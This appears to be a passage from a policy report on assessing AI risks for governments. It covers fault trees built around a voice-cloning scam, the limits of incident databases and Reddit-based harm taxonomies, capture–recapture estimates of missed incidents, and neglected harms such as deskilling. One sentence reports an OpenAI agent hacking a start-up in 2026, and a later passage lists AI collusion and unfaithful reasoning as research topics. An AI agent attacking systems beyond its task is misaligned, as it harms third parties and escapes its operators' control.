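A fault tree starts with the harm, called the top event, and works backwards to its possible causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The tree shows the smallest combinations of events that would cause the harm. According to *PFL* (2023), a paper on the logic of fault trees, US aviation and nuclear regulators require them.

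The method suits a power grid better than a neural network. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can divide a modern AI model that way, and it may fail in ways nobody thought to include in the tree. But a tree can still describe the events around a model.

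Suppose a scammer tries to clone a voice using an online service that is supposed to block uploads of other people's voices. The top event is that the attempt ends with stolen money. For that to happen, three other events must all occur, and an outsider can only roughly bound their probabilities.

| Event | Outsider's bounds | Who could narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| The service fails to block the upload | 0.001–0.05 | The developer |
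| Given a clone, the relative believes the call and tries to pay | 0.01–0.2 | Researchers or police |
| Given an attempt to pay, the bank lets the money go | 0.1–0.5 | The bank |

Multiplying the three lower bounds gives a probability of 0.000001, and multiplying the upper bounds gives 0.005. In a million attempts, between one and 5,000 would succeed. At $8,000 per success, the losses would be between $8,000 and $40 million, which is too wide a range for a ministry to plan around.

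Suppose the developer discloses that the first probability is 0.01. The product then lies between 0.00001 and 0.001, or 10 to 1,000 successes per million attempts, which is a 100-fold range. Knowing the second probability exactly would instead have left a 250-fold range, and knowing the third a 1,000-fold range. If the ministry can get only one of these figures, it should ask the developer for the first.

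It should also establish what the 0.01 measures. If one upload in 100 gets through, a scammer who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one clone. The real chance may be higher because attackers learn from their failures, as Touzet and colleagues point out about phishing.

A missing branch can matter even more than a missing number. If half the blocked attempts move to a downloadable program that has no check, the tree needs an OR gate, and the probability of obtaining a clone becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.5), or about 0.5. Both ends of the estimate rise about 50-fold. The developer's figure was accurate, but most of the clones now come from the downloadable program.

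### Does the arithmetic only dress up guesses?

Critics object that this kind of analysis makes guesses look like measurements. Touzet and colleagues favour quantifying AI risks but warn that people give too much weight to numbers that seem precise. The voice-fraud tree shows how easily this can happen. Instead of multiplying the extremes, an analyst could run a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each probability and multiplies them, thousands of times. If the analyst assumes that the values are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the original bounds, 90% of the results fall between about 0.000006 and 0.0008. The range shrinks from 5,000-fold to about 140-fold, almost as much as it did after the developer's disclosure, but without any new evidence about voice fraud.

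The assumption of independence is also often wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Accounting for such links quickly becomes laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. For catastrophes, there is also no record of outcomes to check the results against.

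Jackson and colleagues reply that building a model is useful even before it contains numbers, because it reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and steps on which the whole chain depends. Once there are numbers, sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time, shows which inputs affect the result most. In the voice-fraud tree, the developer's figure matters most because its bounds are 50-fold apart, compared with 20-fold and 5-fold for the others. That conclusion depends on the bounds reflecting the real uncertainty and the tree being complete, but not on any particular value of the product.

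The reply is convincing when a government is deciding what to ask, but much weaker when it wants to declare a system safe because the estimated risk falls below some limit. Workshop participants noted that many models cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios, so they may give only a lower bound on the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to exact probabilities. These bands at least make the uncertainty visible.

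The most informative fact may also be about a different event from the one a government can most easily change. If banks could stop half the payments that now go through by holding suspicious transfers for a day, doing so would halve the risk, whatever the developer's figure is. A government with no authority over the developer could still require its own banks to hold these transfers.

Developers may have good reasons not to publish such figures, since knowing that one upload in 100 gets through could help scammers. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, with general findings made public and sensitive details shared only with trusted technical bodies. The developer could publish the tree but give the 0.01 figure only to a regulator.

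### What remains unsettled

Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in risk identification, one of which seems to need effort more than new science. Many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less attention to what it is connected to and how people use it. A chatbot that can order warfarin from a pharmacy poses different hazards from one that can only talk about it, even if both run on the same model.

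The established methods themselves have trouble with three of the other problems. Analysts lack a dependable way to capture interactions in which small causes have large effects. They also struggle to foresee unprecedented events, because records of past incidents are little help. And they often assess a model early, before other companies have built products on it, while many harms appear only afterward. Giving outsiders the developer's files would not solve this last problem, because a hospital that installs a medical assistant may know things about its patients that the model's developer never will.

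Fifth, experts do not agree on how to judge safeguards that have hardly been used. An engineer who puts a pressure valve in a fault tree can draw on long experience of how often such valves stick. The developer's 0.01 might come from a month of internal tests against people pretending to be scammers, and real scammers may be more successful.

Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that a risk register record its scope, its assumptions, the methods behind it and every later change. For voice fraud, the analysts would note in the first version that they had considered only online services. An official who later heard of scammers using downloadable software could see that the analysts had not examined it.

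## What can outsiders learn without access to a developer's records?

Outsiders can count only the cases that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and made public, and many cases don't meet all three conditions. A scam call made with a cloned voice may end up in several public databases if a newspaper writes about it, but it won't appear in any if the victim tells nobody. The man who bled after combining warfarin and ibuprofen may mention the chatbot to his doctor, but the hospital will probably record a drug interaction, and no reporter will hear about it.

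### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public and experts. Submissions go into a queue for editors, who have a published guide. Many of the sources are newspaper articles. Submission is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the reports vary in quality, reliability and detail. A case can be missing because no one wrote about it or because no one submitted it.

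The database distinguishes incidents from reports, which are articles or other documents about them. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) retrieved 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from January 2017 to June 2023, or about five per incident. A count of reports therefore measures press attention, since a car crash covered by 40 newspapers would count 40 times as much as a wrongful arrest covered by one local paper.

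Incident counts and report counts are easy to confuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says the database holds 1,600 incidents, while *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) says it holds over 1,600 reports. The first description must be right, because the database has published machine-made labels for 988 separate incidents, and at five reports per incident, 1,600 reports would cover only about 320.

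The OECD's monitor is about ten times larger. According to Rowe and colleagues, it uses language models to catalogue over 17,000 incidents from international news outlets. Because it does not rely on volunteers to submit articles, it should miss fewer of the incidents that reach the news, but it cannot detect those that don't. Part of the difference in size may also come from scope, since the monitor's full name, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, suggests that it counts hazards as well. If one delegation quotes 1,600 and another quotes 17,000, they may still agree about what has happened.

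A third collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). According to *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), it sorts entries into systems, incidents, issues and data, and only the incidents are harms or hazards. Its total number of entries is therefore not a count of incidents. It also records effects on the organisation responsible, such as legal trouble or a damaged reputation, which a ministry would want to separate from harm to the public. Like the other two collections, it depends on somebody reporting the harm first.

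The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each one by domain, cause and severity. It adds no cases of its own, so a scam that appears in both counts as one incident.

### How reliable are the labels?

People labelled the incidents in the AI Incident Database before software did. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote a harm taxonomy for the database that separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, and harms that have occurred from harms that may occur. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the result, and a random selection gets a further check. The process is careful but slow, and 214 incidents had CSET labels by the time of *Lessons for Editors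 of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, told TIME that trends are very hard to see in a database that puts self-driving cars and chatbots together without a comprehensive structure. His tool uses a language model that can label the whole database, but how often the model is wrong is less clear. The AI Incident Database presents the tool as a proof of concept. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the model's ratings with an expert consensus on ten incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and one more from each of the three most common. Ten incidents can show which categories the model gets wrong, but they are too few to establish an error rate, because a model that rated all ten correctly could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

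Even with some errors, the labels give a rough picture of what reaches the database. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed these counts in July 2026:

| MIT domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |

These add up to 948 of the 988 labelled incidents. If each incident has one domain, the other two domains (human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms) have only 40 between them. An older edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* had just one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. An incident needs a date and a victim, but a data centre's electricity use and the slow decline of a profession have no obvious date or victim.

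The split by timing is even more uneven, with the model classifying 958 incidents as occurring after deployment and 22 before it. Harm can start inside a company, as when an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up in 2026, but outsiders mostly see products that people already use.

Trends in the database are hard to interpret for a related reason. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to systems that lack capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. But one kind of incident can make up a smaller share of the total while harming as many people as before. If newspapers report 100 dangerous errors in chatbots' drug advice every year, and their reports of scams rise from 100 to 300, the errors fall from half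 of the total to a quarter.

### What newspapers choose to cover

Because so many cases come from the press, journalists' habits affect what the databases contain. Allaham and colleagues studied these habits in English-language news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, an index of online news, for 40 AI-related terms. After removing aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 links, but they could retrieve only 31,252 articles (17.5%) because the other pages had disappeared or required payment or registration.

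GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found 36,793 negative impacts in 12,385 of the articles and sorted them into the seven MIT domains. Compared with 300 impacts that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model's labels scored an average of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false labels. The lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered a domain. An article could cover several.

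| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harms receive the most coverage in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use receives the most in the other four countries. Coverage differed between countries by more than chance would explain in every domain except privacy and security. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the UK treats malicious use as the most important category, but it leads there by only 1.2 percentage points, and the order might have been reversed if paywalls had excluded different articles.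 They also note that an English-only sample misses local perspectives in countries such as India and South Africa.

Between a quarter and almost half of the articles discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm, but those harms account for at most 4% of the labelled incidents in the AI Incident Database. This contrast is more striking than the differences between countries. Journalists often write about lost jobs and energy use as trends or warnings, so there may be no single event to submit to the database. A ministry that monitors only incidents would miss a large part of the concerns covered in its country's newspapers.

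In the United States, coverage of AI risks also varies with an outlet's political leaning. Allaham and colleagues grouped 7,893 American articles by the outlet's leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% and 36.2%, respectively. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared least often in right-wing outlets (25.7%) and most often in centre-right ones (40.2%), so coverage does not change steadily from left to right. The right-wing group is small, at about 460 articles.

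The same label also covered opposite complaints. In the discrimination category, right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and an image generator that showed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Officials who add these articles together as evidence of public concern about discrimination will wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

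### What people post about themselves

People can post complaints on Reddit without having to interest a journalist. Rowe and colleagues built a taxonomy from these users' own descriptions. They collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, in the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in an earlier sample. They left out comments because their copy of Reddit included only some of them.

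A Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, flagged 575,000 posts as describing harm from AI, summarised them, and extracted 1.6 million short phrases describing what had gone wrong. It merged these into 43,000 and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy. The computing cost $3,515 in total, which almost any ministry could afford.

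Two of the researchers then compared the result with the MIT domain taxonomy. Of its 24 subdomains, they judged that the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 and partly covered 8. For example, it had a place for AI-assisted cyberattacks but none for weapons. It did not reach the remaining three:

- concentration of power
- environmental harm
- AI welfare and rights

Some posts did mention these subjects, but too few to form a category. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. A user whose AI agent has deleted all her files knows what happened and which program did it, but she has no comparable way to notice that a few companies are gaining power over everyone else.

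Reddit posts described harms that the MIT taxonomy omits or names only in general terms. In about 8,500 posts, users grieved the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Both peaks were visible within days. A coder using the MIT taxonomy would probably file these posts under overreliance, which covers the users' attachment but not the company's decision to withdraw the model. In other posts, delivery drivers said they could not tell how an algorithm set their pay, and employees said their managers had ordered them to use tools that did not yet work.

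The numbers warrant more caution than the categories. The most common label, general frustration, applied to 45% of posts, and much of that frustration concerned routine faults that a government has no reason to regulate. Nobody checked whether the events in the posts had happened. Reddit's users are also more likely than most people to be young, male, American and well educated, so they probably include few of the elderly people targeted by voice scams.

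The filter also made mistakes. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts by hand. They report that 70% of the flagged posts were correct and that the filter caught 97% of the harm posts in the sample, which implies one miss among the 50 unflagged posts. But the full collection has about nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. If the same error rates held there, roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts would be wrongly flagged, and the filter would have missed about 100,000 harm posts. It would then have caught about 80% of the harm posts, not 97%. The estimate of missed posts is based on a single miss, so the true number could be far higher or lower.

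Sorting posts into categories was harder than finding them. When two researchers checked the model's labels, they agreed with each other 72% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31. Rowe and colleagues argue that kappa is misleadingly low in their checks because nearly all the answers were "correct", which made chance agreement high. They recommend using the taxonomy to decide what to investigate, which seems right. Most of the team works at Google, which may also matter because the forums they started from included some about Google's own chatbot. But they plan to release the prompts and a dataset of summaries so others can repeat the sorting with a different company's model.

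### Testing a product as a customer

Outsiders can test a product that anyone can use without waiting for complaints about it. In two of the cases Hutiri and colleagues collected, journalists cloned their own voices to test the voice checks that banks and tax offices use to identify customers. The tests exposed a weakness before any customer had lost money, and the journalists needed no records from the bank or the software company. By this report's definitions they found a hazard, although the study lists both cases as incidents.

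A health ministry could test chatbots in the same way. It could write 300 questions about combining warfarin with common painkillers, using brand names and several languages, and have pharmacists mark the answers. If the chatbot made no dangerous mistakes, the ministry could be about 95% confident that the rate of dangerous mistakes on similar questions was below 1%. (The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.) Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many of these questions patients ask, which only the company knows. At a million questions a year, it would allow up to 10,000 dangerous answers.

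Anyone can easily check such tests by putting the same questions to the same product. But the company may have changed the model in the meantime, and the results don't apply to systems it has not released. Testers also find only the faults they think to look for. If a ministry wrote all its questions the way a pharmacist would, it would miss an error that appears only when a patient misspells the name of the drug.

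Hutiri and colleagues separate harms that a tester can measure in a model's output, such as false or dangerous information, from harms that arise later and elsewhere, such as financial loss or the misuse of public services. In one of their cases, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report fake bomb threats and send armed police to schools and private homes. No test of the software would have shown how the police would respond, so someone has to study the police to learn that.

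### Harms that produce no incident

Hutiri and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and an internal database to build a taxonomy for speech generators, the programs that produce synthetic voices. They found 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023. In two of them, grandparents paid because they believed a grandchild had been in an accident. Judging by the comments under the FTC's warning, there must be far more such calls. The two cases are enough to justify a category for this fraud, but too few to estimate how common it is.

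The taxonomy classifies people by how a speech generator affects them. They may be its subject, as when a company sells a copy of an actor's voice, or they may interact with it, suffer because of it, or be unable to benefit from it. The researchers found no incidents involving the last group. They acknowledge that a taxonomy derived from reported incidents leaves out harms that nobody has reported, and give the example of people with speech impediments, who could gain a great deal from synthetic speech but may find that it doesn't work for them if the designers did not consider their needs.

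A man with a severe stammer tries a program that promises to turn his speech into a clear voice, gets gibberish and gives up. Such a case would never reach a database, because he has lost no money, a journalist has no event to describe, and he may assume that the fault is his own.

Hutiri and colleagues kept the category anyway, listing three types of harm in it (stereotyping, erasure and homogenisation) and noting that they had found no incidents. A ministry could sensibly do the same, because if officials delete every category without a case, nobody will think to look for cases there.

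### Estimating how many cases the lists miss

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If most of the second batch is marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease two registers have both missed. With two lists of incidents, the formula is

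N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose 2,000 AI incidents happen in a country in one year, but only 500 could ever reach the news. The rest happen to people who do not know that AI was involved, or who have signed a confidentiality agreement, or whose story is too dull to print. One database lists 400 incidents and another lists 300, and 240 are on both. The first database therefore contains 240 of the second one's 300, or 80%. If it contains 80% of all incidents, the total is 400 / 0.8, which is 500. The formula gives the same answer:

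N = (400 × 300) / 240 = 500

Together the lists contain 460 different incidents and miss 1,540, but the estimate suggests that only 40 are missing. The estimate accounts for the 40 newsworthy cases that both databases overlooked, but not for the other 1,500, which had no chance of appearing on either list and so don't affect the overlap. A government could easily conclude that its monitoring is 92% complete, when the true figure is 23%.

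The formula also assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker completely violate this assumption, because the tracker relabels the database's incidents. If someone entered 1,600 incidents for each list and 1,600 for the overlap, the estimate would be 1,600, implying that the lists had missed no incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a better pair, but both draw on the news, and a story reported worldwide is likely to enter both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

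Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analysts overlook 40 of the 240 shared incidents because newspapers described the same events differently, the estimate rises from 500 to 600. The databases would also need a common definition of an incident, which they do not have.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied capture–recapture to AI incidents. Hutiri and colleagues searched four databases for the same kind of event, which suits the method, but they did not estimate how many cases all four had missed. To try it, researchers would have to record which databases contained each incident and agree on when two entries describe the same incident.

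A better second list would come from a source other than the news. Suppose the ministry could draw a random sample of 200 from all 2,000 incidents, perhaps through a household survey. About 46 would already be among the 460 in the databases, and the formula would give (460 × 200) / 46, or 2,000, the true total. In practice, a survey can only ask people about harms they noticed, and the victim of a cloned voice may not know that AI was involved.

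## Which harms do the existing lists leave out?

Comparing a risk list with other lists can reveal some of its gaps. In the 2025 revision of their preprint, Slattery and colleagues recorded which of their 24 subdomains of risk each document they reviewed mentions. The average document mentions 8. The fullest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, mentions 19, or 79% (the preprint's summary gives 70%). A government that adopts one published list can therefore expect it to lack about two-thirds of the subdomains.

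Coverage is thinnest in these five:

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |

A low figure can mean that people have neglected a risk, that the risk is new, or that the documents have a different focus. Multi-agent risks look new. Their 5% amounts to three documents, and the one by Hammond and colleagues is entirely about them. The MIT team also added this subdomain late, so it may have filed some older mentions under other subdomains. The figure for unequal performance is probably too low, because a coder who must choose one label could classify a speech recogniser's failure on some accents as unfair discrimination instead. AI welfare appears in only two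 documents, perhaps because many people doubt that an AI system can be harmed.

About 14 of the 65 documents (21%) mention competition between developers. This is an old worry, so novelty can't explain the low figure. Scope may explain part of it, because a taxonomy written for testing a chatbot's answers has no reason to mention competition. If 20 of the documents had that kind of scope and none of them mentioned competition, the share among the other 45 would be 31%. A ministry should do this calculation before it calls a risk neglected, though a taxonomy that suits a chatbot tester may still leave out risks that a diplomat needs to know about.

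Slattery and colleagues also did not assign 203 entries, about 13% of the total, to any domain. Some are probably just vague, but anyone looking for a missing category could start with them.

### What developers write about their own models

Few of the documents come from the companies that build the most capable models. Google DeepMind wrote several and ByteDance one. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied what developers themselves worry about, using model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers write these cards to describe their models.

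In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 14% of them (64,116) had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or similar topics, down from 17% in October 2022. Nearly 53,000 of those sections still contained the default text asking the developer for details. 96% were exact copies of another section, which left 2,672 cards with a section of their own. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who adapt an existing model often reuse its text.

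GPT-4o extracted the risks from the 2,672 cards, and its output agreed with human annotations in 90% of cases in a sample of 50 cards. After the researchers removed near-duplicates by hand, 2,863 risks remained. Some are more specific than anything in a general taxonomy. Examples include trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and trouble with images damaged by compression, either of which a tester could check in an afternoon. Others, such as "makes mistakes", would apply to any model.

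The researchers then compared the cards with the 967 risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| MIT domain | Model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |
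| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of what developers report falls in the other domains, discrimination and toxicity (44%) and system failures (37%). These two domains account for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers are right to worry about them.

### Do experts have a blind spot for fraud?

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that researchers overlook malicious use is weak. The difference between 17% and 22% is small, and 71% of the documents in the MIT team's 2025 revision cover malicious use, almost as many as cover system failures.

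The incident shares are also a questionable benchmark, because they reflect what newspapers report. Rao and colleagues accept this for socioeconomic harm, which researchers write about more than four times as much as its share of incidents would suggest. They call this attention forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear and get less press. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case that researchers' lists underrepresent malicious use. If the press missed 30 slow harms for every 100 incidents it recorded, malicious use would make up 22 of 130, or 17%, the same as its share of the lists. Correcting for gaps in press coverage could also raise the share of malicious use, since victims often keep quiet about scams.

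For developers the gap is much wider, 4% against 22%. However, the 4% is a share of 37,401 mentions, including those in copied cards, and the cards with their own text yielded only 3,588 distinct risks. If a thousand people adapt a model and keep its card, one developer's omission is counted a thousand times. As in the MIT database, a share of mentions also depends on how finely authors split the other risks, so the share of cards with a warning about misuse would be a fairer measure.

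Some developers may also be describing hazards rather than the harms that follow from them. One card warns that a video model "outputs realistic faces", while the incident database records what people did with such faces, as when scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues rightly object that the warning is too vague to help anyone prevent a scam, but its writer had noticed the capability.

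The cards are also poor evidence about frontier developers. Individuals and small teams can upload models to Hugging Face, and presumably wrote most of the cards, while several leading companies keep their best models off the site. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) examined technical reports and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven leading series of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. They found that developers had considered malicious use from early on, and had recently paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But their search terms did not include "fraud" or "scam". So neither study can establish whether frontier developers have considered voice-cloning scams, such as a call to a grandmother in her grandson's voice. The developers' internal records might, but outsiders cannot read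 them.

### Harms that build up slowly

Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for two other harms, deskilling and addiction to chatbots, in developers' documents and found little about either. Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill that people no longer practise because an AI system does the work. Technical researchers also neglect both harms. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. The count comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the results by hand. Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, they would still make up less than 1% of all the papers.

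The published lists have categories for emotional dependence and cognitive decline, but few people are testing for these harms. The MIT taxonomy includes emotional dependence in its definition of overreliance, and people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" in its definition of lost agency. About a third of the documents it covers mention each of these subdomains.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why these harms are neglected. Most laws do not require companies to address them, and companies profit when people use their products more. The harms are hard to observe. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and academics tend to follow the industry's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this explanation rests heavily on their own perception.

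Skill loss is hard to observe, and for a risk list this matters most. A tester can find a toxic sentence in a single answer, but has to measure a person over months or years to find a lost skill. Suppose a country's pharmacists use AI software that flags dangerous drug combinations, such as warfarin and ibuprofen, and after a few years their own ability to spot them falls from 95% to 90%. Nobody notices while the software works. Then it fails for a few days, and the pharmacists miss 100 of the 1,000 dangerous prescriptions that arrive, instead of 50. Hospital records would show 50 extra human errors and no AI incident, because the AI system was off when the patients were harmed.

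There is some evidence that AI assistance can leave people less skilled. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continued use of AI assistance. They also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help understood the code less well. The novices' problem was more a failure to acquire a skill than the loss of one, which may be harder to notice because they had no earlier performance to compare it with.

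The evidence on addiction is weaker. In a four-week study by Fang and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that most of the research relies on what people report about themselves at one point in time, often in unusual groups such as users of a single companion app. They also note that no diagnostic manual yet recognises addiction to AI.

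A health ministry that is unsure about deskilling can at least measure how well staff work before it installs the software. If it waits for better evidence, it will lose the chance to record this baseline.

### Harms that combine

Most classification schemes give each risk a single label, which can't show that a risk combines several harms. Rao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to put each incident in one of the seven MIT domains "without overlap". One entry in the repository describes AI-generated content that spreads false information, discriminates and leaks private data. GPT-4o filed it under misinformation, while the MIT team had filed it under discrimination and toxicity, so each label left out two of the three harms.

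Two risks sometimes cause more harm together than they would separately. Suppose a chatbot leaks a customer's messages, and a scammer learns from them that her grandson is travelling in Spain. With the leaked information alone, the scammer would defraud one person in 1,000, and with a cloned voice alone, one in 200. With both, the scammer sounds like the grandson and knows where he is, and defrauds one person in 40. That is 2.5%, compared with 0.6% if the two separate rates are added. An official responsible for privacy and another for fraud could each assess their own risk correctly and still miss most of the combined risk.

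Safeguards can also interfere with one another. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite a warning from Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest systematically studying how such measures affect one another and who is harmed when they conflict.

Few people are likely to do this, because work on AI risks is split between two research fields. AI ethics deals mostly with injustice and other present harms, and AI safety mostly with dangers from AI systems' current or possible future abilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and laboratories, all available by July 2025. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's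 positions and how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Based on these scores, they classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

A paper on noisy sensor data has no need to discuss racial bias, and one on biased loan decisions can ignore rogue AI, so the 95.4% does not measure hostility or even neglect. The scoring is also uncertain. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so these higher figures are not an independent check.

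The different vocabularies matter more to someone compiling a list, because an author who reads only one field will miss concerns found mostly in the other. Those found mostly in ethics papers include automated decisions that people cannot appeal and algorithms that manage people at work, while those found mostly in safety papers include AI systems that collude and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Merging lists, as the MIT team did, solves that problem but cannot supply research on interactions that nobody has studied. Of the 163 papers that engaged with or drew on the other field, only six considered whether AI systems that are safe individually remain safe together.

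### People the authors did not consult

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that methods for involving affected people in research are common in AI ethics but almost absent from AI safety. Rao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own comparison, which includes nothing directly from users, affected communities, consumer and human rights groups, or specialists in fields such as healthcare and energy.

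Consulting affected people can change a category's definition as well as add categories. The MIT taxonomy defines exposure to toxic content as AI exposing *users* to it. Some companies pay workers to label violent images so that a model can learn to block them. These workers see far more such images than users do, but they are not users, and the harm occurs before the model is released. Someone classifying their case would probably file it under declining job quality, next to low pay. Asking a few of these workers to find their own complaint in the taxonomy might have led to a definition based on what a person sees rather than on whether that person is a user.

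Such omissions are more likely when a list is written far from where the harm occurs. In a country where many people do this work but no company builds AI models, the most familiar harm may get only a brief mention in lists written elsewhere. That country's government can collect testimony without anyone's permission and bring it to negotiations, where the developers' own governments may not have such evidence.

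### Does a list of everything guide anyone?

Adding every omitted harm would make the lists harder to use. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the choice of which AI risks to address first as a triage problem, and an official with five staff cannot watch 24 subdomains closely, let alone the 276 pairs they form. Longer lists may not prompt more thought about risks either. Hugging Face's model card template included a prompt to describe risks, but developers left it unanswered in nearly 53,000 cards that had a risk section, and a longer template would probably not have made them think more carefully.

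This is a good argument against treating a taxonomy as a work plan, but it does not justify deleting categories. An official can search a long list in seconds and keep a separate short list of what staff are working on, so anything left off the short list stays on record in the long one. Chalkidis and Søgaard also draw on the political scientist Deborah Stone's point that defining a problem is a political act. Companies have an interest in which harms count as problems, and their influence is harder to detect if the short list is the only one.

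A long list still needs a standard for new entries. One possible test is whether a category would change who acts or what they do. Deskilling passes this test because telling pharmacists that software makes errors won't keep them in practice, but regular sessions without the software might. The category "makes mistakes" fails it. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry state the situation and context in which harm could occur. A bank can do little with "outputs realistic voices", but it can train staff to respond to "a cloned voice asks an elderly customer for urgent money and tells her to keep the call secret". Pairs of risks can be added when a case or a worked-out scenario gives a reason, instead of adding all 276 at once.

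## Which incidents do developers leave undisclosed, and how do they come to light?

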